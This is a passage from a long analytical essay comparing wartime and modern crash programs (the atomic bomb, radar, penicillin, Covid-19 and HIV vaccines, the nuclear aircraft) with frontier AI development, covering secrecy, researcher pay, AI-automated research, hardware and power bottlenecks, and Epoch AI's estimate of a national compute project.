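Compartmentalization could not prevent Soviet espionage, because the spies included people who needed to see several parts of the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 and helped with the theory of implosion. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, also passed on a description of the implosion bomb. The Soviets seldom paid for information. They appealed to the good of the world, and the Soviet Union was an American ally at the time.

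Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. The Soviets restarted their program in earnest in early 1943 and tested a bomb in August 1949, about six and a half years later. By that estimate, it would have taken them seven and a half to eight and a half years without spying, or 1.2 to 1.3 times as long.

Secrecy also gave information away. Soviet scientists realized that the Americans must be working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing. In August 1945 the US government released an official history, the Smyth Report, so that scientists would know which subjects they could discuss. The first version included a sentence about the reactor poisoning that had slowed the first Hanford reactor. The government removed that sentence from the second version, and the Soviets noticed the deletion by comparing the two texts line by line.

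### Why radar and penicillin moved faster by sharing

The MIT laboratory kept its purpose secret from outsiders, and its founders named it the Radiation Laboratory as a disguise. But it exchanged results with the British, the armed services and the manufacturers. A government program also let all the groups working on radar exchange inventions and coordinate their patents. Engineers had to know what the others were doing to design parts that fitted together.

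The penicillin program depended on competitors sharing what they knew. OSRD's medical committee brought together Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. Most were reluctant, so the committee passed them progress reports from the Peoria laboratory to convince them that mass production would work. The War Production Board later contacted 175 possible producers, included 20 in the program and spent much of its effort getting them to exchange methods. A. N. Richards, who chaired the medical committee, credited this exchange with greatly raising output. Hospitals also received free penicillin in return for detailed reports, which gave doctors pooled results from more than 10,000 patients.

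Historians give poor exchange between American and British chemists as one reason the effort to synthesize penicillin failed. They also cite the difficulty of the chemistry and a shortage of penicillin to test.

Drug companies would not give the malaria program promising compounds if their competitors could see them, so officials set up confidential categories of information. William Mansfield Clark, who led the program, was keen to protect the companies, while Bush and Richards wanted more disclosure. The compromise worked well enough that the final survey covered compounds from more than 100 companies and institutions.

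### Gross's study of secret patents

These cases come from programs that people later judged successful, so they could be misleading. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied secrecy on a much larger scale. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and could stop examining the patent application. It issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 applications. Inventors under an order could offer the invention to the government but had no right of appeal, and those who disobeyed could go to prison for two years.

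Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents can't isolate the effect of secrecy. Patents that had been secret later received about 2.6 more citations than similar patents, against an average of 4.6. Gross therefore compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders on November 30, 1945, so an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. He compared each year's secret patents with ordinary patents from the same year and technical field. If secrecy discourages later inventors from building on an idea, the secret patents from 1940 should do worse in this comparison than those from 1945.

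Among companies without OSRD contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, relative to ordinary patents. The difference came mainly from inventions made three or four years after the original, and then it faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have delayed follow-up work without permanently suppressing the ideas.

Companies with the highest share of secret applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies without government contracts. Gross also searched DuPont's product catalogs for technical terms that had first appeared in patents. Terms from secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 editions but as common as terms from other patents by 1949.

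The orders kept the inventions secret. New words from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only after 1945.

Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on later citations for OSRD's own contractors. They could ask for permission to show a secret invention to suppliers, and they had the military as a customer. That fits the radar case, where secrecy toward outsiders did little harm because the people who needed the information had it. The study is limited as evidence about crash programs because it leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents, the Patent Office did not record citations systematically until 1947, and citations measure later invention rather than how quickly a wartime team finished its work.

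### AI's researchers work for competitors

Companies employ most of the people who build frontier AI. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, found that nearly 70 percent of new PhD graduates in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, companies produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models of 2024. But AI companies compete and hire one another's staff, whereas OSRD's physicists all worked for the same side.

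They pay extraordinary sums to do so. The amounts in the table come from company announcements, press reports and, in one case, a rival.

| When | Offer or deal | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Meta's signing bonuses for OpenAI staff, according to Sam Altman | $100 million |
| June 2025 | Meta's purchase of 49 percent of Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta | About $14.3 billion |
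| July 2025 | Google's deal to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding company, and hire its chief executive | About $2.4 billion |
| Mid-2025 | Meta's package for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher | About $250 million over four years |
| Mid-2025 | Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over six years (Meta disputed this account) |

Deitke's reported package comes to $62.5 million a year. Oppenheimer earned about $10,000 a year at Los Alamos, or $180,000 in today's money, so the package is worth about 350 times as much. Patriotism held wages down during the war, and American physicists had no rival project to join.

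Such pay can still make sense for the company. A researcher who raised the productivity of OpenAI's $10.6 billion of research compute in 2025 by 0.6 percent would be worth about that much.

The gain for AI as a whole is much smaller, because a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta leaves a gap at OpenAI. Groves and Bush could send people to the project that most needed them. An AI company can do this only with its own staff, who may leave. Tulloch, a founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down Meta's first offer but joined in October 2025. Two more of the lab's founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

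High pay does help by drawing able people from physics, finance and universities into AI, as the war drew physicists into radar. But these recruits need time to learn the work, and the companies are mostly bidding for people who have already helped train a leading model.

### Can AI systems replace scarce researchers?

A company that cannot hire enough researchers might use its own models instead, an option no wartime project had. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led each task.

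Even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly and for free, people would still have to do the other 74 percent, so by the formula for serial steps the research could go at most 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The limit would be 2 times if Claude's share were 50 percent and 4 times if it were 75 percent. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that cheap AI labor could let a company try experiments it would otherwise have skipped.

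OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In Ord's terms, these systems are taking over much of the grind, but it is less clear how much insight they supply.

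Skeptics object that the pace of AI progress has not doubled for any sustained period. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. The best score on the index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the average of about 15 points a year since 2024. If AI were already doing much of AI researchers' work, one might expect a clear acceleration. But an acceleration might not show up in the index, because later points may be harder to gain.

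The best evidence on the other side is an outside finding in November that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier. But the finding covers one company over one year, and METR thinks its own index for Anthropic may overstate the gains. The objection would be much weaker if Anthropic were still moving at that pace a year from now.

Cunningham and co-authors argue that the feedback loops are weak, meaning that better models speed up the making of still better ones only a little. A simple model with invented numbers shows why the strength of the loop matters. Suppose a company improves its models by 10 percent, and this speeds up research enough to bring a further gain of f times the first one, which brings another gain of f times that, and so on. The total is

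10 + 10f + 10f² + ... = 10 ÷ (1 − f) percent

The 10 percent becomes about 14 percent with f = 0.3 and 100 percent with f = 0.9. If f is 1 or more, the gains do not shrink from one round to the next, and the total has no limit. A company can therefore use AI for a large share of its research and still see only a moderate speedup, as long as f stays well below 1.

### How little AI companies keep secret

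AI companies used to publish nearly everything. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategic papers for six months. Most leading companies now describe what a model can do but say little about how they made it.

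They have also begun to compartmentalize. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted who could know about sensitive projects. Staff working on o1 had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in shared offices. Employees on other teams may therefore repeat work or miss useful connections, as the staff at Oak Ridge did.

A trained model is easier to protect than an idea such as a new training method, which a researcher can explain in a few minutes. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored in one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a company limits the data leaving its servers to one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost twelve days to copy the model, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025.

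Researchers also change jobs often. California, where most of these companies have their main offices, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees may not take documents or trade secrets, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centers. But researchers who leave still remember which experiments failed. Los Alamos lost its main secrets despite its fence and mail censors, and an AI company cannot lawfully do most of what the Army did there.

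Rivals can also learn from a finished product through distillation, which means training one model to imitate the answers of another. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. A company that sells access to its model cannot completely prevent distillation.

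One measure of how much stays secret is how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models overall. Epoch AI estimates the lag at roughly four months. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came out four months after OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1.

The four-month lag is near the short end of Ord's range for atomic secrets, which leaked after roughly two months to two years. But a short lag can have causes other than leaks. DeepSeek's researchers could have reached their method independently, as several physicists did with the chain reaction, and they knew from o1's success that the effort was worthwhile. Open models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

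The estimate also starts from a model's release, not the end of its training. While Anthropic withholds its new frontier models from general release, rivals can't distill them, and the public comparison won't show any lead Anthropic gains internally.

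## Do these conditions produce speed, or do they only accompany the successes?

The four fast projects had most of the six conditions, but that does not prove the conditions made them fast. People remember the atomic bomb, radar, penicillin and the Covid-19 vaccines because they worked. To learn whether free spending or secrecy saves time, we also need to study projects that had them and failed. We also cannot observe how long the bomb would have taken without the war.

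### The problem with famous successes

A list of successes can mislead about what caused them. Suppose governments start 100 urgent projects and spend freely on 80 of them, and one project in ten finishes early, whatever its budget. Eight of the ten fast projects will have had generous budgets, and a historian who studies only those ten may conclude that money made them fast. Comparing the 80 well-funded projects with the other 20 would show that money made no difference.

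People tend to remember the crash programs that succeeded. Wellerstein observed in 2013 that almost every week someone called for a "new Manhattan Project", for causes that included cancer, AIDS and nutritional supplements. People less often cite the War on Cancer, which President Nixon launched in 1971. That program looks like a failure because cancer still kills so many people, although doctors can now treat many kinds of it.

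Gross and Sampat concede that no one can say for certain which features of OSRD's work were essential, because there is no record of what would have happened without it. Much of the evidence also comes from the people who ran the programs, who may not be objective. And OSRD had advantages that a future program may lack, without which Gross and Sampat think it might have failed. The American economy was running well, unlike Britain's or Germany's. Bush's committee began work almost eighteen months before the United States entered the war. OSRD could also draw on existing basic research and a small scientific community.

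Sponsors also spend more on projects that already look promising, so successful projects would tend to have big budgets even if the extra money did little. Roosevelt, for example, approved a large bomb effort only after British calculations suggested that a bomb would work.

A better test is to compare a success with a project that had many of the same advantages and turned out differently.

### The Covid-19 vaccines and the missing HIV vaccine

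In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, according to AAMCNews' *The hunt for an AIDS vaccine approaches 40 with hope and caution*. Scientific American's *25 Years Later* reports that many scientists were just as optimistic. The first trials began about three years after the announcement, only a year later than she had hoped. But after more than four decades, no one has a vaccine that works well enough to use.

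A lack of money was not the main problem for HIV vaccine research. IAVI, a nonprofit that develops HIV vaccines, reports that yearly spending on this research rose from $327 million in 2000 to $961 million in 2007. In 2022 the US National Institutes of Health spent nearly $600 million, 81 percent of the world total (IAVI 2025), so the total was about $740 million. If spending changed steadily between these years, it came to roughly $17 billion over 22 years, compared with the roughly $10 billion that Operation Warp Speed started with.

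HIV researchers also tried several methods, and one company planned production before it knew whether its vaccine worked. *The Repeated Setbacks of HIV Vaccine Development* (Harris, 2021) describes a $122 million venture to make over 200 million doses a year of AIDSVAX, which then failed in two large trials. The table compares how well the main methods have worked against the two viruses.

| Method | Against HIV | Against Covid-19 |
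|---|---|---|
| Whole virus, killed with chemicals | Mostly avoided as too dangerous; one candidate dropped in 2007 | Several vaccines in use, including Sinovac's |
| Purified viral protein | AIDSVAX failed | Novavax's vaccine worked |
| Harmless virus carrying HIV or coronavirus genes, with or without added protein | One trial found 31 percent protection; several others found none | Janssen's and AstraZeneca's vaccines worked |
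| mRNA | Small early trials only | Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines worked |

Four vaccine methods worked against Covid-19, so choosing the right one mattered less than it seemed to in 2020. None of them has clearly worked against HIV. Klasse and Moore (2022) point out in *Reappraising the Value of HIV-1 Vaccine Correlates of Protection Analyses* that scientists still argue about the trial that found 31 percent protection, and that a later trial of a similar vaccine found no protection.

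Most people infected with the coronavirus develop an effective immune response (Johnston, Scarlatti and colleagues, *HIV vaccines*, 2021), so vaccine makers could aim to produce a similar one. HIV researchers had no such example to copy because people do not clear HIV on their own. Scientists therefore cannot tell from recovered patients which immune response would protect someone (Gray and Corey, *The path to find an HIV vaccine*, 2021).

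The virus is also very hard to attack. It mutates so fast that, by one estimate, the viruses in a single patient can be more varied than all the flu viruses in the world during a season. A dense coat of sugars hides much of its surface. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) explains that the immune system tends to attack the most conspicuous parts of the virus, which differ from strain to strain, so the resulting antibodies work on few other strains.

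AIDSVAX shows how an early, measurable target can mislead. The vaccine made volunteers produce antibodies against the protein its designers had chosen, but the volunteers caught HIV as often as people who received a placebo.

Dan Barouch, a vaccine researcher at Harvard, told AAMCNews that mRNA would not solve this problem either. Researchers could try more things more quickly, but they still had no immunogen (a substance that provokes an immune response) that worked. In the formula for parallel routes, mRNA lets researchers run more routes but does not make any one route more likely to succeed. If each approach has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working in a given year, a single approach takes 1,000 years on average and ten take about 100. That would be a time compression of 10, but the program would still be slow. The lack of an HIV vaccine therefore does not prove that the money saved no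 time.

The comparison has other weaknesses. HIV research never had a program like Warp Speed, with large advance orders and officials reordering the rules. Its trials also took longer because far fewer volunteers caught the virus. And the two programs were not independent, because some of the speed of 2020 came from decades of slow work on HIV. Harris argues that researchers developed or improved several vaccine methods while failing to stop HIV, and that those methods later worked against Covid-19. Janssen, for example, used the same type of carrier virus in its HIV trials and its Covid-19 vaccine.

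Funding for that work has become less certain. Daniel (2026) reports in *Last year was disaster for an HIV vaccine trial* that the American government awarded $45 million for an African program to develop an HIV vaccine, and that a trial was close to starting when an order from President Trump halted it in early 2025. The National Institutes of Health also decided that year to stop funding two large research consortia. AVAC, an HIV prevention group, says they received about $67 million a year, roughly a tenth of world spending on HIV vaccine research.

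### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946, the US Army Air Forces began work on a nuclear-powered bomber that could have stayed in the air for days without refueling. The program had experts from the Manhattan Project, strict secrecy and two competing designs. General Electric wanted to heat air by passing it straight through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney wanted to use liquid metal to carry the heat to the engines. In 1948, scientists meeting at MIT judged that a nuclear aircraft was probably possible but would take about fifteen years and $1 billion.

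The government spent about that much time and money without flying an aircraft on nuclear power. General Electric ran a jet engine on reactor heat alone, but only on a test stand in Idaho. From 1955 to 1957 the Air Force flew a converted B-36 bomber with a working reactor to test radiation shielding, but ordinary engines powered the plane. President Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961 and told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

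Shielding was the main difficulty with nuclear aircraft. Each added layer of a given thickness cuts the radiation by the same factor, so a reactor with a tenth of the power needs only a slightly thinner shield. Engineers therefore couldn't solve the weight problem by building a small aircraft. They also needed fuel that could survive the temperatures of a jet engine for long periods. The Navy used much of the same science for its submarines, which can easily carry a heavy shield. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955.

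The aircraft program was not a true crash program. Its budget averaged about $67 million a year, less than a tenth of what the bomb project spent in 1944, and officials repeatedly changed its goals and funding. More money might have produced a test flight. But by the late 1950s the Air Force had long-range missiles and tankers that could refuel bombers in flight, so it had little need for the aircraft. The program had many of the bomb project's advantages, but it lacked steady commitment and a product clearly worth building.

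### The wartime atomic programs

The atomic programs of the Second World War are a fairer sample because all five major powers started one, so historians can count the failures as well as the success. All five also began with much the same published physics.

**Germany.** German officials set up a secret program in April 1939, months before the American government did anything. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, learned that a bomb would take years, and he left the project small. Wellerstein calls the German work exploratory, because Germany never committed the people and resources needed to produce bombs. Its physicists also wrongly ruled out graphite, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged. For most of the war they arranged their uranium in layers, and they didn't try a lattice of separate pieces, which works much better, until February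 1945, weeks before Allied troops arrived.

We can't tell whether Germany failed because it spent too little or because its scientists had too little to show. Ord suggests that slow progress on the reactor may have contributed to the program's low priority. The small budget also made mistakes harder to correct, since a larger program might have checked the graphite again.

The Soviet Union stopped most of its atomic work after Germany invaded in 1941, and even in 1943 it had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff on the project. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945. By then his scientists had access to stolen designs, and Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work.

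Ord explains that this proof was valuable because, without it, a government had to spend heavily without knowing how much would be enough, and it would lose everything if it stopped too soon. He compares this to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. After Hiroshima, Stalin knew that a large enough effort would succeed.

The Soviet Union and Britain both knew far more at the start than the Americans had in 1942, but both took longer to test a bomb. The Soviet Union took four years, compared with two years and ten months for the United States from September 1942. It had less uranium and an economy that the war had badly damaged. The head of the Soviet program estimated that uranium captured in Germany brought its first reactor forward by about a year. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. Both countries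 had less industry to spare than the United States, so the American program's speed depended on more than knowledge.

The American program's spending also rose more than a hundredfold in its last three years, and nearly all the visible progress came then. This is probably the best evidence that spending sped up the work, because the country and many of the scientists stayed the same. But the theory had improved by then too, partly thanks to the British.

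### Comparing the cases

The table shows how eight programs score on the six conditions and on prior science, meaning whether scientists already understood enough to design something that would work. For rules, a program gets a "yes" if officials waived them or if few applied. The scores are judgments, and another person might change several.

| Program | Clear target | Several routes | Free spending | Few or waived rules | Pooled talent | Secrecy | Prior science | Result |
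|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Test less than 3 years after full commitment |
| Microwave radar | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Working set in 2 months |
| Penicillin | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | On general sale in under 4 years |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Authorized in 11 months |
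| HIV vaccine | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | None since 1984 |
| Nuclear aircraft | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Canceled after 15 years |
| German atomic bomb | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | No working reactor by 1945 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, some of it stolen | Test 4 years after the all-out order |

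Three conditions look necessary, because all the programs that succeeded had them: a clear target, most of the science they needed, and a sponsor determined to finish. Determination is slightly different from free spending. Penicillin's plants cost only about $30 million, but the government pressed companies to build them and helped them get scarce equipment. Germany started with much the same nuclear physics as the United States but lacked this commitment.

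Clear targets, prior science and commitment seem to produce speed only together. Germany had most of the science for an atomic bomb but not the commitment, and HIV researchers had a clear target and a lot of money but not the science. OSRD's attempt to make synthetic penicillin failed, although it had the same sponsor and urgency as the successful mold program. Even all three conditions may not be enough for great speed without spare industrial capacity, which would explain why the Soviet bomb took longer than the American one.

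Some of the conditions look unnecessary. Secrecy seems the least useful, since the Covid-19 vaccines succeeded without it and the German bomb and the nuclear aircraft failed with it. Radar succeeded with one main approach, so a project does not always need several. The table is weaker evidence about rules, because most of these programs faced few. HIV vaccine researchers faced the usual rules for testing medicines, but their largest trials went ahead and the vaccines failed.

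Eight cases are weak evidence for any of this. One good counterexample can show that a condition is not always necessary, but a few successes that share a condition cannot show that it is. If 80 percent of all urgent projects had a clear target, there would be a 41 percent chance (0.8^4) that four fast projects picked at random all had one, even if a target did nothing for speed. Seven conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and the table covers at most eight of them.

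Luck mattered too. Ord points out that if the Americans had known early that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb, they might have given up on plutonium. Instead they found out in 1944, after work on implosion had begun.

Prior science best separates the successes from the failures, but it is also the hardest condition to judge during a project, because we learn only in hindsight whether scientists knew enough. In 1984 it was reasonable to think they knew enough to make an HIV vaccine, since they had already made vaccines against polio, measles and several other viruses using methods that nobody fully understood. In 1939 many physicists doubted that an atomic bomb was practical.

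### What kind of obstacle does AI face?

For AI, the crucial question is whether the remaining obstacles are engineering problems or gaps in knowledge. Engineers at Oak Ridge knew what uranium they needed and had several plausible ways to get it, so money and parallel work brought the result sooner. HIV vaccine researchers still don't know what immune response to aim for, so more money mainly funds more attempts.

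Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a strong case for the engineering view in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at about 90 percent. He answered the common criticism that models cannot learn on the job as people do by saying that broad training and a much longer working memory might be enough, and he described extending that memory as an engineering problem. His main doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as basic scientific discovery. If he is right, AI companies are in a position like that of the bomb's planners in 1942, and spending more should bring AGI sooner.

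Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence took the opposing view, telling Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. In his view, models are far worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He thought a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away and would need new ideas. LeCun has a similar complaint about language models, but Sutskever's carries particular weight because he helped start the scaling approach.

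Events since then have favored Amodei on some points. GPT-6 Astra did well on unfamiliar games that test how efficiently a system learns, which is evidence against the claim that models barely generalize. AI's results on measurable tasks have also improved steadily as companies added compute and better training. That looks more like engineering than like the search for an HIV vaccine, where four decades of trials produced one disputed success.

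But AIDSVAX is a reason for caution, because it too did well on the measure its designers could check. Similarly, AI models may keep improving at tasks a computer can grade but improve much more slowly at tasks that need judgment. A small piece of evidence for this is that METR's researchers found the evaluations AI models designed for them in 2026 useless. Sutskever's view would look stronger if such work remained poor after another tenfold increase in compute, and Amodei's would look stronger if it improved about as fast as coding and mathematics.

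## What still slows AI down, and could a government-run project remove it?

If Amodei is right that AI mostly faces engineering problems, its progress depends on how quickly companies can get chips, electricity and buildings, and how quickly they can use them to train models. Many of these steps must happen one after another. Companies already spend a larger share of the economy on AI than the Manhattan Project did at its peak, so a government-run project would mainly add legal powers that companies lack.

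### How long each step takes

The lead times in the table are rough. Most date from 2024 and 2025, and the waits for memory and power equipment may have changed since.

| Step | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Building a chip factory | 2.5 to 4 years | TSMC in Kumamoto, Japan: 2 years 8 months from groundbreaking to mass production |
| Making a chip in an existing factory | 3 to 4 months, plus packaging | – |
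| Building a memory factory | 2 to 4 years | Micron in Idaho: begun in 2023, first output expected in mid-2027 |
| Building a power plant of over 3 gigawatts | About 5 years | Epoch AI's estimate from past plants |
| Getting a large gas turbine | 3 years or more | GE Vernova had sold nearly all its output through 2028 by late 2025 |
| Getting a large transformer for the grid | About 2.5 years | Wood Mackenzie's average for mid-2025: 128 weeks |
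| Building a data center | 4 to 16 months at the fastest | xAI's Colossus, 2024: just over 4 months |
| Final text-prediction training run | About 3 months | Berg and Ho assume 100 days |

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Its factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years to reach mass production, almost a year longer than its first plant in Japan.

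These waits overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total delay. A developer that wants more chips next year can outbid others for the output of existing factories. But if developers together want more chips than those factories can make, they have to wait for new factories.

Memory has become a similar problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips beside the processor so that data moves quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large amounts. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it could make in 2026. Memory makers have lost billions of dollars in past gluts, so they are wary of building factories for demand that may not last. AI companies could speed up construction by paying in advance, as Operation Warp Speed did with vaccine makers.

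### What private money has already shortened

Private money has helped most with data centers. xAI finished its Colossus data center in just over four months. Berg and Ho write in a footnote that people in the industry would consider 16 months very impressive for a project like this, which makes the time compression about 4. xAI skipped some of the slowest steps by putting 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and bringing in gas generators while it waited for more power from the grid.

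Money also helped with packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. This was the main bottleneck for AI chips in 2023, and TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024. Packaging lines are much simpler to build than chip factories.

Electricity has been harder to speed up. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania if its owner restarted it. The owner later moved the planned restart from 2028 to 2027, still three years after the deal. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

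### Trial runs

A developer could double its chips and finish the same training run in half the time. But companies have mostly used extra chips for larger runs, so the big runs still take months.

AI developers test a new model's design with smaller trial runs, which Berg and Ho call "derisking runs". Training methods and equipment that work at one scale can fail at the next. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more staff effort than expected.

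The trial runs can be short. On a cluster that takes 100 days for its final run, a trial a tenth of the size takes 10 days and one a hundredth of the size takes a day. But the company can only run them this fast once most of the cluster exists. Researchers then have to study the results, find the cause of any failure and try again. A larger staff may not find the cause much sooner.

Reinforcement learning adds another wait when the practice tasks are long. Suppose a model attempts tasks that take eight hours each, and the company updates it after each batch. The company can run thousands of attempts at once, but 100 updates, one after another, would still take about 33 days. Companies can shorten this by updating the model before the slowest attempts finish, but this makes the training somewhat worse.

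### The power to jump the queue

The bomb project could use government priority ratings to get scarce materials, which no AI company can do. Before Groves took charge in September 1942, the project was rated AA-3, too low to compete with ships and aircraft for steel and machinery. Groves asked Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, for the right to use AAA, the highest rating. By Groves's account, Nelson refused until Groves said he would advise the president to abandon the project because the Board would not cooperate. He saved AAA for emergencies and bought most things at lower ratings.

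The Manhattan Project could also borrow from other parts of the government. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tons of silver to wind the magnets at Oak Ridge.

The modern version is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the government put a rating on an order, which the supplier must generally accept and fill before unrated ones. Orders rated DX, the higher of the two ratings, also go ahead of those rated DO. The government can also use the Act to lend money or guarantee purchases so that suppliers expand. Companies that cooperate under a government-approved agreement get some protection from antitrust law, as penicillin makers did in World War II.

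Giving one buyer priority mostly shifts the delay to other buyers. Suppose a turbine maker builds 20 gigawatts a year and has orders for 80, so a new buyer waits four years. A national AI project with a top priority rating that needed 7.4 gigawatts would take all the output for about four and a half months, and everyone else would wait that much longer. If utilities were among those waiting, people might face higher electricity prices or a less reliable grid.

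The same thing happened with vaccines. Berg and Ho note that the government invoked the Act over 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics ran short of Tepezza, its drug for a thyroid disease that can damage eyesight, because the factory that filled its vials had to make vaccine doses first.

The Act also can't reach many of the companies that matter most to AI. The United States could order Micron to put a project first, but TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch. The US government would have to persuade these companies or their governments. Congress must also renew most of the Act's powers every few years, and it let them lapse in October 1990 as the country prepared for the Gulf War.

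The government could also use the Act against AI companies. In February 2026, news organizations reported that the Defense Department had threatened to invoke it to make Anthropic drop limits on military use of its models.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Berg and Ho (2025) give the most detailed estimate of how much a national project could speed up the growth of compute. They imagine a project, started by the US government, that pools private companies' chips and other AI resources and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assume the money and political support are there and ask what physical limits would allow. They don't recommend or predict such a project.

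At Apollo's share, the project would have $244 billion a year for three years. Its compute would be

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10^11) × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

The factors, in order, are:

- the share of the money that buys hardware
- three years of purchases, with chips giving 30 percent more compute per dollar each year
- the yearly budget in dollars
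- the operations per second that a dollar buys
- the seconds in a 100-day run
- the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice
- a doubling from doing the arithmetic with less precise numbers

Berg and Ho also used a different method, which assumed that one project took over nearly all of Nvidia's projected sales to American buyers, about $230 billion of hardware a year. That is equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second at peak, so at 40 percent of peak speed, 27 million of them would do about 1.9 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho's own figure is 3 × 10^29, and their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027.

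That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that of xAI's Grok 3, the largest run when Berg and Ho wrote. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, 500-fold growth takes about four and a half years, so a run of this size would have come in the second half of 2029. Berg and Ho round the gain to about two years. Counting from July 2025, the time compression is between 1.6 and 1.8.

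About half of the gain needs no extra money. Berg and Ho estimate that merging existing compute would give the project four to five times as much as the largest single developer has, an increase that takes a little over a year at the usual growth rate.

**Power.** Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. They considered a single site, which is the hardest case because splitting the run between sites would spread the load. American companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and Berg and Ho think the government could use the Defense Production Act to concentrate enough of it in one place. The government could also take power from plants near a large data center already under construction. Expanding the site at Abilene, Texas, to 7.4 gigawatts would take only 2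 or 3 percent of the state's generating capacity.

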